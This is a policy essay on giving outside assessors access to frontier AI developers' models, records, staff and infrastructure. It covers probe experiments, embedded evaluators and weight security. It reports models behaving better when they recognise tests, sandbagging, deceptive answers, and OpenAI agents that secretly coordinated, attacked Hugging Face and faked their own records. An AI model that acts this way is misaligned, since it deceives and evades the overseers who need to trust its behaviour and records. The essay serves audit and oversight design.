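Since then, models have become better at recognising tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that evaluators must now assume test recognition affects every black-box result. Apollo and OpenAI ran an experiment in which they edited o3's reasoning. Removing its remarks about being in a test raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Test awareness doesn't always show in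 the written reasoning. In its model Mythos Preview, Anthropic found written signs of it at a rate of 0.8%, but found unwritten awareness at a rate of 6.5% using tools that read the model's activations.

Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have access to a model's activations by default wherever they can reasonably suspect sandbagging or test awareness. If a developer can suppress a model's internal representation of being tested, outside evaluators should have an equivalent tool. More generally, outside evaluators should get whatever access the developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that the outside evaluators don't need it.

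Apollo tests models for frontier developers, so it would benefit from these changes. Its best evidence supports a narrower request than the one in the paper's title, because the o3 experiment required editing the model's reasoning but not reading its activations. The parity principle is useful to rule writers because it puts the burden of proof on the developer and keeps up with new methods. Its weakness is that a developer that never looks inside its own model would not have to let outsiders look inside it either.

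### An experiment on what access is worth

These arguments show that deeper access allows more techniques, but not how much it improves the audit or whether an assessor could do as well with more data. Goyal and colleagues set out to measure both.

They replaced the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network *h* that takes the information available to an auditor, *S*, and produces an estimate *h*(*S*) of what the auditor wants to know, *ψ*. They trained probes on cases with known answers and scored them on new cases, using many combinations of access, data and compute. Access ranged from the final output, through its probability or raw score, to the hidden layers one at a time, starting nearest the output. Data was the number of queries or transcripts. Compute was the number of adjustable parameters in the probe, not the compute needed to run the audited model. They ran each combination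 64 times with different random seeds.

A level curve connects the combinations of access and data that score equally well, like a contour on a map. If it joins a point with little access and much data to a point with the reverse, an auditor can use more of one to make up for less of the other.

In the first task, the probe estimated a model's fairness gap, which is the difference between its average predictions for two groups. If a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. The team trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. With moderately large probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs. With two people from each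 group, an auditor who simply subtracts the approval rates can only get 0, 0.5 or 1, and access to the model's internals doesn't enlarge that sample.

**Manipulated responses.** In the second task, a hypothetical dishonest developer is asked how the model responds to one input, but returns its response to a similar input that gets the opposite answer. The team trained 1,500 small classifiers and used up to 1,400 queries per model. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

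With only the model's yes-or-no prediction, the probe stayed at about 0.50 regardless of data or compute. Averaged over the data and compute budgets, adding the raw score raised the result by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output by 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. The total was only about 0.69, but the average includes probes that had a single query to learn from. Additional queries helped little after about 100.

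How much access the probe needed also depended on how sophisticated the cheat was. The simulated developer chose substitutes whose raw scores were about as confident as the real ones. Against a cruder cheat that picked the nearest input with the opposite answer, the raw score alone gave almost perfect detection.

The third task was to detect lies told by four large language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model had answered true-or-false questions, sometimes under instructions to deceive, and the probe had to identify the lies without access to the instructions. The table gives average AUROC for the largest probes. The columns with hidden layers also include the text and probabilities.

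| Model | Text only, 3,000 transcripts | Text and probabilities, 3,000 | One hidden layer, 100 | One hidden layer, 3,000 | Six hidden layers, 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 | 0.989 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Llama 70B | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 | 0.989 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

On average, one hidden layer with 100 transcripts beat 3,000 transcripts without a hidden layer, but results varied by model. For Qwen, no amount of data in the experiment came close to replacing the hidden layer. The two approaches performed equally well for Gemma, and the extra data did better for Mistral. An access rule calibrated on Qwen would therefore require more access than necessary for Mistral. Probes 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

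Access beyond the first hidden layer added little. On Mistral, five more layers did raise the score from 0.961 to 0.989, but most of that gain seems to arise because the probes received only a compressed version of each layer. A simple statistical model given the uncompressed first layer scored 0.994 on Mistral, and adding the other layers raised that only to 0.997.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not trained on, such as a model denying that it knew the answer to a dangerous question. With full access and the most data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When Llama lied by picking a wrong answer to a dangerous question, probes scored 0.57 using text and probabilities but 0.49, no better than guessing, using all the hidden layers. On average, more transcripts also made probes with hidden layers slightly worse at spotting new kinds of lies. The probes had probably learned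 details specific to one kind of lie.

### When one resource can replace another

Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and compute can be interchangeable. Charnock and colleagues write that different aspects of access do not appear to be substitutable, though they also suggest that output probabilities could partly make up for a short evaluation by reducing the number of samples the evaluator needs. The two papers mostly address different questions. Data can replace access only if the outputs contain the answer. Charnock and colleagues give the example of backdoors, which queries may never trigger, and Goyal and colleagues found the same barrier in the manipulation task, where no quantity of yes-or-no predictions helped.

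The exact exchange rates are much less reliable than this general pattern. The classifiers in the first two tasks took five numbers as input and had three small hidden layers, so they are weak evidence about a frontier model. The probes also learned from labelled examples, and an assessor rarely has thousands of replies already labelled as lies. The contour plots show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which overstates the probes' performance. The averages in the table above do not have this problem.

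The lie experiment also understates what an assessor can do with queries. At the lowest level, the probe received a compressed count of the words in the reply, without their order. In one transcript, Llama replied that Bishkek is a type of Kyrgyz cuisine, which a human assessor could identify as false by reading the text and checking an atlas. An assessor could also ask the same question again in a neutral setting and compare the answers, which is how the dataset's creators established what the models believed. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that other audit methods might do better with the same resources, and they list letting the assessor choose queries along the way as future work.

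### Why developers hold back

Developers worry that outside access puts trade secrets and privacy at risk and makes copying easier. Output probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and activations and gradients can reveal more. Training data may contain personal information, and competitors can train their own models on a model's outputs. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report by the defence think tank RUSI with Google's support, lists seven risks of outside access, including stolen credentials, tampering with the model, and access that continues after the job ends. Charnock and colleagues add that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack, and that supervising outsiders takes staff time.

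Paying customers can already copy a model's behaviour through ordinary queries, so this risk is a poor reason to refuse queries to an assessor. For deeper access, Casper and colleagues propose an interface through which assessors run their own analyses while the weights stay on the developer's servers. To protect private data, assessors could write their tests on a mock model and mock data, and the developer could then run them on the real ones. Assessors who need unrestricted access could work on site, as nuclear inspectors do. None of these measures is foolproof. Casper and colleagues warn that some combinations of weights and activations could allow someone to reconstruct a model even if its weights stay on the developer's servers. They also want a process for settling disputes over specific requests.

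Developers also have less respectable reasons to limit access, since deep access could expose weak performance or careless risk management and lead to legal liability. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Goyal and colleagues' fairness results give some support to the idea that outputs can be enough, but their manipulation results do not. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, favours "fit-for-purpose" assessments "where appropriate", which is reasonable as long as the developer alone doesn't decide what the purpose requires.

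### Choosing the least access that will do

Security specialists follow the principle of least privilege: give people only the access their job requires. Hurel and colleagues apply this principle to outside evaluators, and an expert writing a rule can apply it to each claim in five steps.

1. Ask whether a complete record of the model's inputs and outputs would settle the claim. If so, request queries and concentrate on getting enough of them. If the claim could be false without any visible difference in the outputs, request something else.
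2. Name the version of the model that the claim is about: the public product, a version without safeguards, or an earlier checkpoint.
3. Calculate how many observations the criterion needs, and convert that into queries, computing power and days.
4. Rehearse on an open model with a planted fault, adding one kind of access at a time until assessors reliably find it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) offers a design. One team prepares models, some of which underperform on purpose, and another team has to identify them without accusing the innocent ones. The expert should then repeat the exercise with a different kind of fault, because the lie probes did so badly on new kinds of lies.
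5. Compare the list with the access the developer's own staff used for the same question, and request the equivalent of anything missing or a reason for leaving it out.

For some common claims, the result might look like this.

| Claim | Least access | What is likely to run short |
|---|---|---|
| A hiring model selects two groups at rates within five percentage points of each other | Outputs | Queries: up to 4,800 applicants per group for a margin of error of two points |
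| The public product's safeguards stop certain attacks | Customer accounts and a weakened copy | Skilled testers' hours |
| The model could not help with an attack even without safeguards | A helpful-only version, raw reasoning and fine-tuning | Days and engineering help |
| The developer passed on the model's real answers | Customer accounts that the developer cannot recognise; otherwise raw scores and hidden layers | Examples of known manipulation |
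| The model does not behave better because it recognises tests | Raw reasoning that the assessor can edit, plus activations if the model may be hiding its awareness | People who can interpret activations |
| Safety training removed a bad habit and did not merely hide it | Checkpoints from before and after, and fine-tuning | Computing power |

If the developer refuses to provide an item, the assessor can often still reach a narrower conclusion. For example, without editable reasoning or activations, the assessor could report that the model behaved well in 500 tests, but not that it would have behaved the same way if it had thought the test situations were real.

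## Access to records, staff and premises

Some of a developer's most important claims are about what people at the company did, such as "we monitor all internal use of our models" or "we released Model M only after it met our release rule" (both invented examples). An assessor could not check these claims by testing the model, even with its weights, its activations and unlimited queries, because tests don't show who used the model or who approved its launch.

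To test a company's claim that it monitors all internal use of its models, an assessor needs a list of that use kept for another purpose, such as the records the company uses to divide computing time between its teams. The monitoring log can confirm that the monitor works, but it lists only the activity the monitor caught, so the assessor can't use it alone to find what was missed. The assessor can draw 200 sessions at random from the other list and look for each one in the log. If 12 are missing, the claim is false, and the assessor can ask what the 12 have in common. Perhaps they all ran on machines that one research team had set up for itself. Some machines may appear on neither list, so the assessor should also ask engineers how they run a model when they are in a hurry, and watch one of them do it.

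To check the release claim, the assessor needs the rule in force at the time of the decision, the test results, the paper that the decision-makers had in front of them, and a record of who approved what and when. Dates alone can show, for example, that a safety test finished two days after the launch and so played no part in the decision. Interviews can fill in what the papers leave out, such as an objection raised in the meeting but never written down.

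Internal records also help an assessor judge whether a company has crossed a threshold it set for itself. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August report and extensive internal data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

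When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in October 2025, it used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. These kinds of evidence vary in quality. Documents written before anyone planned the audit are the hardest to tailor to it. A company can take its time over written answers and have a lawyer review them, but it cannot easily disown them later. Interviewees tend to be franker but also misremember, though the assessor can follow up immediately.

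### Embedded evaluators

Developers are reluctant to let much of this material leave their premises, so some assessors have begun to work inside the companies as embedded evaluators, with access close to an employee's. METR had been moving in this direction for some time. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

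The larger promises came in September, after the Hugging Face break-in. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic announced its arrangement in October. As NDTV reported, the company is developing three tiers:

- **First tier:** evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
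- **Second tier:** they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, and they can challenge the redactions in public.
- **Third tier:** they have employee-like access, with similar publication rights to the second tier.

Six METR employees have third-tier access. SecureBio has first-tier access and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

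OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research will examine its four claims about subversion. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. METR sets its own priorities within that run and has preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment evaluations that OpenAI runs after a model's main training.

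The fourth assessor, Goodfire, will analyse model internals to help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. The accounting standard supports that reading, since an assurance engagement has to serve someone besides the party being examined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a board or regulator should not count it as an independent opinion unless Goodfire also writes one for them.

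OpenAI had tried a smaller arrangement over the summer. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the company's internal monitoring system. The table compares that pilot with the two largest embedded teams whose size is public.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Apollo at OpenAI, announced in November |
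|---|---|---|---|
| People | Two | Six | Six |
| Duration | Three weeks | No end date reported | Four months |
| Subject | The system that monitors OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about subversion |
| Systems opened | Internal code and documentation | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can use | Selected models and checkpoints, training data and records, monitoring systems |
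| Exclusions and conditions | OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, whose devices stayed on the premises | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods; the internal messaging tool, Slack |
| Staff | Some technical staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; others only with OpenAI's knowledge |
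| Publication | A broad summary; the researchers could not disclose redactions | No approval needed; METR can dispute redactions in public | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

OpenAI's publication terms improved a good deal between July and November. The two companies now differ mostly in scope. METR can look into Anthropic's practices generally, so if it doubted that monitoring covered all internal use, it could look for other records of use. Apollo could do so at OpenAI only if those records fell within the agreed claims and periods. A fixed list of claims does help readers, who can compare the finished report with it to see which claims Apollo settled. A team with an open remit can spend months on interesting leads without settling any of them.

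Reports differ on Anthropic's exclusions. NDTV says METR cannot see customer data, privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes these as categories that Anthropic can have removed from a publication, which would be much less restrictive. For example, if a new architecture let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, monitors that read the written reasoning would catch less. An assessor who had seen the design but could not publish it could still warn that the monitors had weakened, while one who had never seen it might not notice.

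Legal privilege needs similar care, because a company can have its lawyers run an incident inquiry and then withhold the findings. In American law, privilege protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts. A rule should therefore name the facts that auditors can request, such as the logs, the timeline and the list of affected systems.

### What employees tell the assessor

Apollo cannot publish information from its conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a week on one group of machines, Apollo could ask OpenAI to attest to this, or could look for the gap in the monitoring records.

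This rule makes some sense because the engineer may have the wrong week or the wrong machines, and financial auditors would not base a conclusion on one conversation either. A formal statement is also harder for the company to retract than an informal remark. But requesting attestation can expose the engineer. If only four people knew that the monitor was off, OpenAI's managers can narrow the source to those few people as soon as Apollo asks. It would be safer for the engineer if Apollo requested several months of monitoring records and found the gap there, provided that the agreement covers those records.

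The restriction on contacts makes the problem worse. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts the embedded team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. An employee with awkward information therefore can't have that conversation without the company knowing beforehand. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to people who are not on the list, but assessors who don't know about a problem won't know whom to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees matter because they "help you find your blind spots".

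The NDTV report describes a more open arrangement for METR, which had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. According to UA.News, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This encouragement is welcome, but an audit rule should also give assessors a right to private conversations with staff.

### The companies' reasons and the critics' objections

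Anthropic and OpenAI worry most about trade secrets. They fear that embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters reporting in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Two people familiar with the talks said that, as recently as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

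The measures under discussion included having company employees observe embedded teams at work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. An observer may be reasonable while an assessor reads source code, but would defeat the purpose of a private interview. The ban would significantly limit developers' choice of assessors because the field is so small. If it covered whole organisations, METR could not work at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and one of them would have to find another assessor with comparable experience. A ban that covered only individual staff would be less restrictive, since an organisation could assign separate teams.

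Evidence of risk can also be a trade secret. In a project separate from the embedded programme, METR spent about 11 weeks analysing internal data and interviewing staff to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could also show other developers how to go faster.

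The second argument is stronger than an ordinary claim of confidentiality, because publishing the evidence could increase the risk that METR was measuring. It also suits Anthropic commercially, and readers cannot tell the two motives apart. They can only rely on METR's judgment and its description of what is missing.

Critics of OpenAI's programme mostly object that it falls short of Altman's promise. Von Arx said that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack. Staff messages would be especially useful for assessing the release claim, because people often write things to each other that they would leave out of a formal paper. The messages also contain a lot of personal and privileged material. An assessor could avoid most of it by limiting the search to chosen terms and dates, and having someone bound by confidentiality remove private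 messages from the results.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims being assessed. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and hopes the pilot will lead to something fuller, but he considers the pilot a retreat from employee-level access.

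Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs raised a different objection to Anthropic's programme in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, arguing that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Anthropic had compared its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place permanently in large banks, but Krell pointed out that banks get whole teams of them. Six people with an employee's access also receive an employee's volume of documents, and could spend most of their time keeping up with them. This is a serious problem for a team with an open remit, but less of one for Apollo, whose six people have about 24 person-months to assess four claims. Either team can manage the volume by sampling, as long as it chooses the sample itself and reports which areas it did not cover.

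Even with a larger team, companies would still have leverage over their assessors. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has drawbacks. Anthropic's tiers give a new evaluator a reason to be agreeable, since Anthropic decides whether the evaluator moves up to wider access and more freedom to publish. The conditions for moving up should be in writing before the first review begins and should not depend on its findings.

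### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how access terms limit conclusions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a hacking test communicated through an unsanctioned message board, attacked Hugging Face and sometimes faked parts of their own records. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was on contract, investigated at OpenAI's premises. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

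The parties agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the hacking test itself contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI added the last question, which is fair, though the answer might shift some of the blame from the model to the test. The other six resembled questions in a proposal for such investigations that METR had published a day before the agreement.

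OpenAI set the period at 26 June to 13 July. It chose the end date because, by its account, the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. Hugging Face reported cutting off access on the same day, and the transcripts were consistent with that date. OpenAI chose the start date as the day a model first gained administrator access to the software that later hosted the message board. The investigators had no mandate to check this, so only OpenAI's account supports the start date. Almost everything they reviewed dated from 7 July or later.

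The original plan was for two days on site. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a search is good at finding attackers but can miss agents that helped in other ways. After the investigators noted the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, bringing the total to about 1,300. OpenAI selected this second set with a simple search for agents that had interacted with the main message board.

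To check whether the set was complete, the team then took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. This is the same procedure as tracing 200 sessions to a monitoring log, and it worked well. METR estimates that the agents in the set wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages, but that the transcripts contain only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, because many are missing small pieces.

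Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so three people could not read them all. They delegated much of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This cost about $400,000 in credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and switched off filters that had been interfering with the analysis.

This made the investigation possible, but about 5% of the agents in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. A second model from another company would be a useful check, though OpenAI might reasonably refuse to send its transcripts to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own machines would avoid this problem.

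| Term or limit | What it kept out of the conclusions |
|---|---|
| Seven questions | How the behaviour arose in training; whether it was part of a wider pattern; whether agents would have done worse elsewhere; how well OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned remedies worked |
| 26 June to 13 July | Unsanctioned message boards during training since May; the continuing compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July |
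| Six days in three visits | Repeats of some early experiments on the full set of transcripts; close human reading of most of the evidence |
| Data on request, with no direct access to OpenAI's systems | A small share of messages and activity; exact times for most actions |
| No access to the main model | New experiments on the model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Analysis by AI agents | Confidence that no important error or deception had slipped through |
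| OpenAI's right to redact non-public information | Some figures, details of how the main model was trained and used, and all but 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning |

OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. That is a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it also left assessors without the most important source of evidence. Rules for incidents should require the developer to preserve the model and give assessors a secure way to run it.

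The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and praised their openness. The investigators were free to describe the scope and terms of their work regardless of OpenAI's views, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report says so. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of reasoning, so OpenAI's staff can check the interpretation against the original text more easily than the public can.

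METR also discloses that its investigators knew their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and that this affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions. No redaction clause would reveal this pressure, which exists because developers choose whether to invite investigators. It would ease if developers had to admit investigators after any incident above a stated severity.

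If the work had ended after the planned two days, the findings would have rested on 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked. A fixed number of days is therefore a poor way to define such an investigation. It would be better to agree on how complete the evidence must be, for instance that the assessor can trace 95 of 100 randomly chosen messages to their authors, and to continue the work until the evidence meets that standard.

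### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical point of contact for METR and Redwood's investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the incident. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, gives both sides' accounts.

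Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. According to Balesni, the company no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang wrote that the stated reason for dismissing her was accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards. All three regard the reasons as pretexts and warned that their former colleagues would now be afraid to speak.

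OpenAI denies this. It told NPR the three had broken its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In the statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described, and that it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. It also said it agreed with the three researchers' recommendations on outside assessors. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

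Nobody outside the company has seen enough evidence to decide between these accounts, which may overlap. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes a post in which Korbak pointed out that talking to METR was his job. Someone in that job must decide many times a day how much background an assessor needs, and without a written boundary, the same answer can be both helpful and a leak. Whoever is right, an engineer who reads that the company dismissed its main contact with an assessor over communication with that assessor will probably say less to the next one.

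### Protected channels

Ordinary whistleblower policies only partly cover employees who speak to third-party assessors. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises to protect employees from retaliation when they raise concerns in good faith. It also recognises their right to report to government agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission and the California Attorney General's Office, and OpenAI runs an anonymous line for internal reports. But an assessor working under contract is not a government agency, and much of what employees tell one, such as how the logs work, is not a complaint, though they need protection for saying it too.

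More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter that lists protection from retaliation among the minimum conditions for outside evaluation. An audit rule could put it like this:

> The assessor may speak in private to any employee, and any employee may approach the assessor without informing the developer. Employees may discuss anything within the scope of the audit except the items listed in the annex. The assessor shall not reveal who told it what. Until one year after the audit, the developer shall notify the assessor of every dismissal in the audited teams. If the dismissed employee consents, the developer shall also give the assessor its reasons in writing.

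The annex is meant to protect both sides. It should be short and list specific items, such as "customer records" and "the design of the next model", because a general ban on "confidential information" would cover nearly everything an assessor needs to hear. Official contacts like Korbak need it most, since the developer always knows who they are. If it is unclear whether the annex covers a question, the contact should be able to get a quick written answer from someone with the authority to give it.

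The developer has to report every dismissal in the relevant teams because it should not know which employees spoke to the assessor. The assessor knows who they are and can notice if several of them leave. Someone outside the company therefore hears the reasons for each dismissal while there is still time to ask about them. A determined manager can still find a pretext, and some of the dismissals will be justified.

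Choosing some interviewees at random also helps. If the assessor interviews 20 people, 15 of them chosen at random, a manager who sees one of them leave the room learns very little about why that person was interviewed. Random selection may also reach people who know about a problem but would never have volunteered.

Privacy also depends on equipment. METR's staff at Anthropic use laptops issued by Anthropic, and the researchers in OpenAI's summer pilot used OpenAI's devices. This protects the developer's secrets, but employers can usually monitor their own devices, which makes them a poor way to report a colleague's misconduct. The assessor needs a phone number and a meeting place that the developer does not control, and should use them to arrange and hold conversations, never to remove files.

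## Infrastructure security at the developer and at the assessor

A developer that keeps assessors' laptops on its premises is guarding against leaks through the audit, which is a separate matter from whether its own systems are secure. Audit rules often put both under one heading and require "all parties" to "maintain appropriate security", which nobody can check. An assessor has to examine the developer to find out whether it is secure enough for its claims to hold. Someone also has to check whether the audit gives attackers a new way in, which means examining the assessor, who usually has far less money for security than the developer.

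### What the developer's claims rest on

Claims about safeguards hold only until someone steals the model's weights, and a thief can run a stolen model cheaply. A RAND study on protecting weights from theft (2024) cites estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train, while running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Brundage and colleagues list information security as one of four kinds of risk an audit should cover, along with misuse, unintended model behaviour and wider social harms.

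Claims about monitoring also depend on security. Tracing 200 sessions to a monitoring log proves little if the people being monitored can edit the log. Models may also tamper with evidence. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents sometimes faked parts of their own records. Any rule about monitoring should therefore be paired with a rule about who can change the logs and how long the company keeps them.

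The assessor needs a list of every copy of the weights, including backups and the copies researchers use for experiments. RAND names five settings that need protection: training, research, internal use, the public service, and the premises of any other organisation that runs the model. A model can be stolen from one poorly guarded setting even if the other four are secure. The assessor also has to find out who can alter the code or data on the training clusters (the large groups of linked chips where models learn), because anyone who can might plant a hidden behaviour. RAND's study covers only theft, so it offers little help with tampering.

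Suppose a developer claims that only 40 people can read the weights of Model M. An assessor who checks only the written policy, which lists 40 names, will confirm the claim. An export of the actual permissions might also show six automated accounts whose passwords a whole team shares, and 25 administrators who can grant themselves access at any time. Without any hacking skills, the assessor can get this export and compare it with the personnel list to find people who have left. They can also ask an employee who lacks access to try to copy a harmless file from the same store, and see whether the attempt fails and whether anyone notices.

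Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access to them falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

### What SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 establish

A developer may offer a SOC 2 report instead of opening its systems to an assessor. In this report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The security criteria are compulsory, and the company can add criteria on availability, confidentiality, privacy or the integrity of its processing. The company chooses which system the report covers and designs its own controls, and the accountants judge whether those controls meet the criteria.

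A Type I report establishes that, on a single date, the company's description of its system was fair and its controls would meet the criteria if they worked as designed. A Type II report also establishes whether the controls worked over a period, usually between three and twelve months, and lists the accountants' tests and results. For example, a control might require managers to close a departing employee's accounts within a day. For a Type I report, the accountants would check that the procedure exists and makes sense. For a Type II report, they might pick 25 people who left over six months and look up when each person's accounts were closed.

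ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An organisation must define a scope, assess its risks, choose controls and keep reviewing them. An outside certification body audits this management system, and the certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks. The Statement of Applicability lists which of the standard's 93 reference controls the organisation uses and explains why it leaves out the rest. The certificate gives no results for individual controls, so an assessor will usually learn more from a Type II report on the same systems.

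Neither document establishes that a skilled attacker would fail. Both sets of requirements are general enough to apply to a payroll company, and a developer could hold both certificates for its customer product while leaving the research cluster that holds its newest weights out of scope. The documents are better evidence on security basics such as old accounts, software updates and backups. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that well-run security foundations are important, because security teams need them to put other measures in place and respond to incidents.

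### RAND's five security levels

Unlike a certificate, RAND's security levels specify which attackers the controls should stop, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The research team interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and examined 38 distinct ways to attack model weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study.

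| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multi-factor login; a log of access to sensitive assets |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; guarded data centres; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; approval by more than one person; attack tests by an elite outside team that can see the design and code; two independent layers of security |
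| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Stored weights on a completely isolated network; supervision for everyone who enters; eight independent layers |

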